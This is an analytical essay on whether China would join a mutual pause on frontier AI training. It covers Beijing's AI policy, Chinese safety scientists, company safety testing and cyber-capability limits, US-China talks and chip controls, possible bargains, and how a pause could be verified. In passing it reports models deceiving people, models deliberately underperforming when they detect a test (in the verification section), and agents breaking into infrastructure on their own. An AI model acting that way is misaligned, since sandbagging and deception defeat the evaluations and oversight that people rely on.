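The Chinese government has put much more effort into spreading AI than into restraining it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched "AI Plus", a campaign to bring AI into every part of society. CAICT, a state research academy, argued in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that safety had to be built into the campaign, but admitted that defences against AI risks were still at an exploratory stage.

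DeepSeek's success with R1 in early 2025 seems to have strengthened this push. Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that China's leaders responded with new confidence. They have since treated AI as a source of economic growth and tried to make China self-sufficient in everything AI requires, including chips. Open-weight models are part of the plan. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that these models let Chinese factories adopt AI cheaply, and that data from those factories could improve Chinese AI.

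This spending is also a costly signal, suggesting that Beijing would be reluctant to give up AI's economic benefits. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would reject a pause on frontier training, since factories and hospitals could keep using existing models. The drive for better chips is harder to reconcile with a pause, because the chips that run those models can also help train new ones.

### What Chinese scientists say, and who listens

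Several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. China presents it as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. An association that doesn't test models requires very little of Beijing.

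It has limited power, but its prominent leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yao has called for attention to "existential risks" and warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI.

Zeng Yi, another of the association's leaders, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders, he said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, complained on the same panel that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

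Some of these scientists have also signed statements with Western colleagues. Besides the 2023 pause letter, Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2024 Yao signed a statement from Beijing with Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, that proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That rule would limit recursive self-improvement if governments adopted it, but no Chinese official has offered such a limit.

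It is hard to tell how much the scientists influence China's leaders. Xue has a formal route to the cabinet, and Singer and colleagues find it credible that the association has government support, though they could not establish the exact relationship. TC260 now describes deception much as Yao does, but it may have learned about the problem from the incidents it cites. The government censors public debate but lets these scientists talk about extinction, which suggests that the leaders do not object to the warning. They could still allow it without acting on it.

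### What the companies test and publish

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, much like those of companies elsewhere. A year later, DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without mentioning any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the company may have run tests and kept the results private, and that the model was probably too weak to be dangerous.

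SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch day. The count gives a small model from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, and there is no matching figure for American companies. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more worrying because a pause is meant to address those risks.

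The companies' ambitions make this harder to excuse. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is artificial general intelligence, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his company's ultimate aim. Companies that expect to build systems more intelligent than people have good reason to check whether they can control those systems.

A shortage of compute explains some of the neglect. Hajdari cites industry observers who say that many Chinese laboratories lack the resources for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) also lists safety evaluation among the tasks Chinese developers lack chips for. However, the shortage does not prevent companies from publishing the results they already have.

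### Models delayed or weakened for safety

The best evidence of Chinese restraint so far is a two-week delay by Z.ai, which announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the model's weights. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the weights (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). By Z.ai's figures, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78%.

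Z.ai publicly delayed the open release of a new model for safety reasons. It gave selected partners access first and promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. In The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, this was the first such delay by a Chinese laboratory. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were managing the risks of open-weight models in a more sophisticated way.

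Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. In October, Irregular, an AI security firm, reported that the model had completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The delay in releasing the weights may have given defenders time to fix some flaws, but it did not keep the capability from attackers. Z.ai also lost little by waiting, and the announcement advertised how powerful the model was.

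Other companies have since deliberately weakened their models. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow over AI-powered cyberattacks*. The weakened model still did better than its predecessor. Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, but this is the weakest evidence of the three because Alibaba may have just wanted to sell access.

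Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, this limit rises each time an American company builds a better hacking model, so Moonshot can then release a more dangerous model of its own. If American developers paused, the limit would stop rising, at least for cyber skills and for as long as Moonshot kept its word.

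The government may have prompted some of this restraint. In October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that "world-leading" language models could also face limits on use overseas. Anyone abroad can download an open-weight model, so companies might remove its cyberattack capabilities simply to comply with the rules. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets.

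The proposed ban cannot easily explain Z.ai's delay, which came two months earlier. Moonshot's filtering of its training data also doesn't fit well with a wish to hoard cyberweapons, because it weakened the model for Chinese users as well as foreigners. If Beijing wanted to keep the cyber skills for itself, it would do better to let companies build the full model and control who could use it.

### What would settle the analysts' dispute

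Elmgren, Singer and Guest ask whether China's safety association shows a serious national commitment or is mostly talk. They call it "potentially a kernel of important things to come", but think it faces obstacles to turning its experts' ambition into influence. Carnegie's researchers see Chinese officials growing more concerned about catastrophic risk while also being determined to develop AI quickly.

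Lingua Sinica objects to a *Nature* commentary that urged other countries to follow China's lead on AI governance, arguing that disappointment with Trump does not make Beijing more sincere. Transformer warns that DeepSeek's silence about testing helps Americans who want to race China, though it also makes an international agreement more urgent.

Some people who worry about AI risk now argue that many in their own community believed the Chinese Communist Party was scared of AI, made decisions based on that belief and have not admitted they were wrong. These critics accept that nobody can know for certain whether China would be ready to pause.

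These critics are right that China's top leaders show little sign of fear. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes policymakers who see AI as powerful but governable and rely on standards and state oversight to contain it. But a government can accept limits without being frightened, and the sceptics' evidence about DeepSeek and Qwen dates from 2025, before any Chinese company had publicly delayed a model for safety. The optimists have good evidence that Chinese experts take catastrophic risk seriously, but much less evidence that the state would slow AI development because of it.

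China's handling of its next very capable model could show which side is right. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* set out three possibilities for a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. The developer might release it freely, the authorities might let ministries and trusted companies use it first, or it might stay secret inside laboratories and the government. Z.ai's choice was closest to free release, since it gave partners early access but then released its model to everyone.

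It would be strong evidence of restraint if China withheld a model for many months because of a dangerous capability, and kept it from its own ministries and companies as well as from foreigners. No such case is publicly known, nor is any case of a Chinese training run being stopped for safety. With the invented figures used earlier, the lack of a withheld model should lower the observer's estimate only from 50% to 45%, because even a willing government would probably not have withheld one yet. If the CAC refused to register a model that had failed a test for loss of control, that would be more revealing than another delay by a company, because the government itself would have chosen safety over a Chinese product.

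## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what each would want in return for slowing down

The American and Chinese governments have been talking about AI since 2024. They now have a regular dialogue and have agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not agreed to any limit on how fast or how far either country develops the technology. A limit would require a bargain, because the United States is ahead and China would want something in return for staying behind.

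### From Geneva to the Washington summit

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. The two governments held no second session before Biden left office.

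Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. Neither government had said it wanted to give that decision to a machine, so neither gave up much by agreeing. The agreement also didn't limit which AI models either country could train.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, while DigiChina's *Forum* called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported in July that the two governments planned their first official AI dialogue under Trump, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

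Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same dialogue and channel but uses "artificial intelligence" and mentions no agreement on a name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

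This disagreement would matter in a treaty, because a clause limiting super intelligence could cover every chatbot if it followed the Trump administration's usage, or no existing system if it followed the usual one.

The incident channel is vague as well. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, finds it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The channel could still be useful if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own, a scenario the researcher Christopher LaRoche raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither government currently has a clear way to assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. The channel might keep the incident from leading to war, but it would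 not prevent companies from training such agents.

Trump had ruled out anything stronger before Xi arrived. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

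### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November about what he wanted from the dialogue, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

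Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He called AI "almost completely good", though he said people had to watch it.

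The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI, under which no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the Lima promise on nuclear weapons.

But the only public evidence for the understanding is a television interview with one American official. VOA did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. Beijing may well have agreed, since Xi often calls for human control. Even so, the understanding is too loose to enforce. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would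 work or be monitored. It could require a commander to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole. Armies also have a motive to interpret it loosely. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have tariffs to settle there, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January. They are unlikely to limit AI at the summit. Stan reports that the United States, which is hosting, has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

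### The chip rule and China's reply

The United States tightened its chip controls in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on rented computing power on 15 November and filed it the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced American chips to serve companies with headquarters in China. Suppliers need a licence if a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*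 (2026). A training run that needed 100,000 such chips for 100 days would take more than 36 years on 750 of them. The limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a Chinese company could not easily train a frontier model by renting a little in many places.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts some American companies.

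China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus. It promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". In these remarks, neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

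The Chinese government had responded in much the same way to an earlier measure. In October, Washington ordered its federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The Commerce Ministry condemned the order as discriminatory but, in the same statement, urged the Americans to "make good use of" the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Beijing has therefore been willing to keep talking about AI while restrictions tighten. It might not accept a slowdown under those conditions, because it would have to give up far more than it does by talking.

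The chip rule adds weight to Lizzi Lee's question about what cooperation on safety can mean while Washington restricts China's compute. Lee also told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that each country wants to ensure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it. Beijing could easily see a pause under the present controls as another chokepoint, because China would be promising not to train advanced models while Washington denied it the chips to train them.

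### Why China might ask to be paid

A freeze that began on the same day in both countries would preserve the American lead, and some Chinese commentators already suspect that Washington wants this. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued in July that the Americans were using the talks to lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. The Global Times accused the United States of prolonging the contest to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

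A freeze on training would also not stop the competition in chips. American companies could keep building data centres during the freeze and resume training with more compute. China could use the time to improve its chips. Each government would have to guess which country would gain more from the freeze.

A freeze would hurt China if it expects to catch up with the United States, because it would lose the chance to do so. But if China expects to fall further behind, a freeze would protect it, and the United States would be the one with a reason to refuse. What each government would want in return for slowing down therefore depends on what it thinks would happen without a deal.

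Suppose a continued race is worth 5 to Washington and 3 to Beijing, while a freeze is worth 9 to Washington and 2 to Beijing. Beijing would refuse a freeze on those terms because it would lose 1. Washington would gain 4, so it could offer a concession worth more than 1 to Beijing and less than 4 to Washington, and both would be better off than if they raced. If Beijing refused the first offer, that would show only that the offer was too small. But if Washington is so confident of winning that it values the race at 10, it would rather race than accept a freeze, even if Beijing asked for nothing.

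A deal is hardest to reach when both governments expect to win the race, because neither will then give up much to stop it. There are signs in 2026 that both do. Bessent says that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", while Chinese state media claim that Washington sought talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

### Whether chip controls help or hinder a deal

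People who want both a slowdown and tight chip controls, as Dario Amodei does, have two good arguments. The controls protect the American lead, which gives the United States and its allies more time to slow down before China catches up. They also give Washington something to trade. China has asked for access to technology more consistently than for anything else in AI, so it might make a promise in return for looser controls that it would not make in response to warnings about runaway AI. On this view, the answer to Lee is that the restrictions come first and Washington eases them in return for Chinese commitments.

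For that to work, Beijing has to believe that Washington might lift its export controls. BIS (2026) announced the chip rule as a national security measure and named no condition for lifting it. Chen predicted in July that the United States would not compromise on export controls, and that its strategy of containing China would become more obvious after the midterm elections. BIS announced the rule less than two weeks after the vote. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and pressure from Congress may explain the timing better than any plan, but the timing will still have strengthened Chen's view in Beijing.

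American politics makes an offer harder to believe. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so Chinese negotiators might doubt that any relief would last. The Trump administration is divided too. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets BIS's unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release as a sign of disagreement.

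The Treasury's role could also make a trade easier. Bessent leads the talks with China on AI, and his department wrote the restriction China most wants removed. If Trump wanted to exchange chips for limits on training, Bessent could both negotiate the limits and help write the concession.

An offer of more Nvidia H200s would give Beijing little reason to slow down. The H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence, and Bessent told CNBC that they have ordered very few. China would value newer chips much more, but it could use them to break the agreement, and Washington could not take them back.

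Rented computing power would be a safer concession. If Chinese companies used American chips in data centres in Singapore or Malaysia, Washington could let them rent more each month that China kept its promise, and cut them off if it cheated. The new rule would help by requiring licences that the United States could grant or refuse. But it may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and that the agency had backed a bill to widen its powers. If a court struck the rule down, Washington would lose one of the best concessions it could offer.

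Washington might also trade its concessions for something other than an AI pause. China controls supplies of minerals that American industry needs, and The Straits Times reports that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Trump also wants to settle tariffs and sell farm goods. He could ease the chip controls in return for minerals and soybean purchases, without getting any limit on AI. He would then have less to offer for a pause, and China would have more compute.

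### Terms the two governments could consider

The table sets out what each side would gain and fear under five possible terms, most of which a deal could combine.

| Term | US gains | US fears | China gains | China fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute limit on each training run | Keeps the benefit of better methods and more chips | Chinese developers do more with the same compute | Formal equality | Americans get better models from the same limit |
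| Capability cap at the level of the best American models | No Chinese lead, and a larger stock of chips | Loses its lead, and China may not stop at the cap | Parity | America restarts as soon as China catches up |
| Eased chip controls | A concession it can stop if China cheats | China uses the chips to race ahead | Compute for industry and research | A later government restores the controls |
| Shared benefits | Gives China less reason to race | Loses sales and military advantages | New medicines and tools without winning the race | Dependence on American systems |
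| Shared safety research | Less dangerous Chinese models | Reveals methods and weaknesses | Tests it lacks the chips to develop | Reveals how good its models are |

An equal limit on the compute used in each training run is the easiest to write down, because governments can count arithmetic operations. But equal compute does not produce equal models. If American developers got twice as much capability from each operation, a Chinese company would need a run twice the permitted size to match them. The United States also has at least 2.8 times as much compute as China, so its developers could run more experiments under the same limit and find better methods sooner. China might instead ask for a limit on each country's total training compute, which Washington would resist because it would take away most of the American advantage in chips.

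A cap at the level of the best American models would suit China better, but it would require the United States to stop first. If American developers had a six-month lead, they would wait about six months before Chinese developers reached the cap and had to stop too. By the time Washington learned whether China would keep its word, the United States would already have given up its lead in models. It could still restart faster than China because it has more chips, which would protect it against cheating but worry Beijing.

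The cap would also create a safety risk, because it would allow a second group of companies to build models as capable as the ones that made people want a pause. Washington would probably want China to keep models near the cap closed, since nobody could recall an open-weight one. Beijing would then have to restrict the open-weight releases that have won its companies many users abroad.

Shared benefits could appeal to people in China who care more about using AI than about building the largest model. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June that China's greatest advantage lies in its factories, its range of industries and its cost-conscious business owners. A country that mainly wants to use AI might accept a cap on training if its companies could buy the best tools for their factories and hospitals. But Beijing would have to trust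 the United States as a supplier just after it had banned Chinese AI from its civilian agencies. A joint laboratory of the kind Goldstein and Salib suggest would make China less dependent on American companies, though the laboratory would keep developing AI.

Shared safety research would require the least from both governments, and Bessent already expects some of it. It is still risky, because a test of whether a model can attack a power grid could help a developer train a model to do it. Beijing would also have no reason to stop training in exchange for shared research, because each government would want the other's models to be safer even if the race continued.

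The most promising package would probably combine a cap on AI models that China could reach with rented compute. Washington would release the compute in stages, as China showed that its companies were keeping their models closed and below the cap. China would get parity and more computing power for its industries. The United States would give up its lead in models but keep its advantage in chips, and could cut off the compute if China cheated. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times). He is probably right while Trump is president, because any such package would require the United States to stop first.

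### Which government is the holdout

Neither government has publicly proposed a slowdown to the other, so neither has formally refused one. But on the present record, the United States is more opposed than China. Trump has repeatedly rejected the idea in public, and his officials oppose any international body that could run an agreement. Xi has asked for coordination and human control of AI, but has neither accepted nor ruled out a limit on development.

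China's calls for cooperation do not make it a willing partner, because Beijing risks nothing by making them while it knows that Washington will refuse to slow down. Xi wants AI to advance with "speed and stability". Trump's claim that China also wants to leave AI exactly where it is may be true, but Xi's public remarks neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more room to approve talks. But it also gives him little reason to trade the lead away. He may reconsider if a serious incident frightens him or if China catches up. Congress could pass a domestic pause over his veto, but it could not negotiate with Xi in his place.

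An American offer would test China's intentions better than another round of dialogue. If Beijing rejected a US proposal for a cap that Chinese developers could reach, with access to computing power in return, China would be the holdout.

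## How a Chinese pause could be checked

Inspectors could start much of the checking of a mutual pause quickly if both governments let them in. The more precise methods need devices that engineers haven't yet built, or haven't yet tested against a government determined to defeat them. Secret data centres are the hardest thing to rule out, and ruling them out gets harder as developers learn to train better models with less compute.

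### What each government would declare

Verification would start with each government declaring its AI chips, the data centres that hold them and what the chips are doing, including any training runs. Chips are a better starting point than software or data because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few factories make the most advanced ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, divides the remaining verification work into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of compute are true and that nobody is using large amounts without declaring it. The researchers point out that a cheat would choose whichever part of the system was least likely to catch it. Perfect surveillance of declared data centres would therefore be of little use if a government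 could easily hide another one.

How hard a pause is to check also depends on what it allows. If data centres had to shut down, inspectors would only need to confirm that the power was off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) regard a complete shutdown as reliable even where subtler methods leave doubt. But a pause on training would leave existing models in use, so most of the chips would keep running. Inspectors would have to distinguish a data centre answering users' questions from one training a new model.

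A cap on capability would suit China better than an equal compute limit, but it is harder to check because inspectors would have to test the models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that inspectors would need to be sure they had the real model, and that both sides would want to protect their secrets during the test. Testing methods are also immature. As China's own standards committee has noted, some models already underperform deliberately when they detect a test. A low score therefore would not prove that a model was below the cap.

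### How inspectors could test the declarations

Inspectors could begin by visiting the declared data centres. In a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips at each site and installing cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, but each government would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

Inspectors could also stay permanently. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Its 28 suggestions for checking AI research include similar auditors at leading developers, and it names OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek among the organisations to watch. But the nuclear inspectors work for the same government that licenses the plants, and a Chinese auditor at OpenAI would be much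 harder to accept.

Inspectors could use compute accounting to check what chips are doing, which a chip count does not show. Under this method, a data centre's operator records all the work done there and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. For example, 50,000 chips provide 36 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can prove that 35 million of those went on serving existing models, one million remain unexplained. With chips that manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over seven such months, the unexplained hours could add up to a training run that breaks a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

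Inspectors could test the record by rerunning a random sample of the work and comparing the results. If 5% of the entries were false, checking 60 random entries would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. If only 0.5% were false, inspectors would need to check about 600 for the same chance. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may miss small violations.

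The work would have to be run again somewhere both countries trusted, because each wants to hide the models and code involved from the other. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how a neutral data centre might do this. When a developer's chips finish a piece of work, they produce a cryptographic commitment, a digital fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The developer later brings the data to the neutral site, where inspectors can confirm that it matches the fingerprint. The site then runs the agreed tests and shows the inspectors only the results.

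Some of this technology already exists. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets people run approved code on private data without seeing the data. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the idea with UK AISI and Anthropic. Harack thinks the method is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep out government hackers as skilled as those of the US or China.

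Other devices could monitor chips while they run, some by copying the data the chips exchange over the network and others by measuring signals such as power use. Engineers could fit some of these devices to existing chips. Features built into the chips could give more precise evidence, but the inspecting country would have to trust the chipmaker. China would not readily accept an American company's security features as proof, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's.

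A chip could also help prove its location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies.

A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a question in text requires much less data exchange. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to chips outside it. The groups could run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to anyone's code, which makes this one of the better options for two countries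 that distrust each other.

Few of these devices would be ready if the two governments signed an agreement soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years, though they expected most methods to take years of research. Shih, Song and colleagues still find in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing. A pause beginning in 2027 would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras, chip counts and switched-off machines.

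Checking a pause would also depend on people, since anyone working on a secret project might report it. If each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 200 staff would have about an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 staff an 18% chance. Scher suggests rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He cites an American programme for reporting financial crime that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them to interview staff at chemical sites. These methods could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose staff for their loyalty.

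| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Available today? | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Yes | Low, because it needs no permission |
| Power records | Large, steady electricity use | Whether the user is running AI | Yes, if utilities cooperate | Moderate |
| Chip accounting | Missing chips and unexplained chip-hours | Chips that appear in no records | Partly | Moderate for sales records, high for records of use |
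| On-site inspection | False counts at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Yes, with permission | High |
| Devices that record chip use | Undeclared training at monitored sites | Chips without a device | Mostly not | High, unless the device protects secrets |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, wherever they are | Small projects with loyal staff | Yes | Low for voluntary reports, high for compulsory interviews |

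Inspectors could catch most violations by combining several imperfect methods. If six independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have about an 88% chance. That would deter most cheating, but if the incentive to cheat were as large as Amodei fears, the chance might need to be about 93%. The methods would also be less independent than this calculation assumes, because the same government could control the power records, the factory records and the staff.

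### What could stay hidden

Satellite images are the obvious way to look for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory say these images reliably reveal sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place beside a fairly small building. Smaller data centres can be harder to identify because they can use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels.

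The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which an image-classification program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

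Electricity records could help narrow the search. The same paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, though this probably misses many in China. Inspectors could visit that many, but they could not easily visit all of the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. High power use around the clock also doesn't prove that a site is a data centre, because factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can show the same pattern.

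Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity for 180 days. The total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (180 × 86,400) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A site with 10,000 chips would use 14 MW if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. By September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a secret run of that size would need about 80,000 chips and 110 MW. Satellite images should reveal the larger site, but the smaller one is close to the size below which they are unreliable. Inspectors would also need to find the site early enough for the other country to respond.

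Whether the smaller run would break an agreement depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose limits differ by a factor of 1,000. The table shows what it would take to reach each limit in 180 days under the same assumptions.

| Limit on one training run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 0.2 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 2.3 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 225 MW |

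The hidden run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would break the two stricter limits but be legal under the loosest one. Satellites could enforce only the loosest limit, which would allow runs twice as large as Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. The strictest limit comes from MIRI's draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) for a coalition led by the United States and China. A limit that low can work only if inspectors know where nearly all the chips are.

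Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work with today's supply chain, because a secret factory for frontier chips is not currently feasible.

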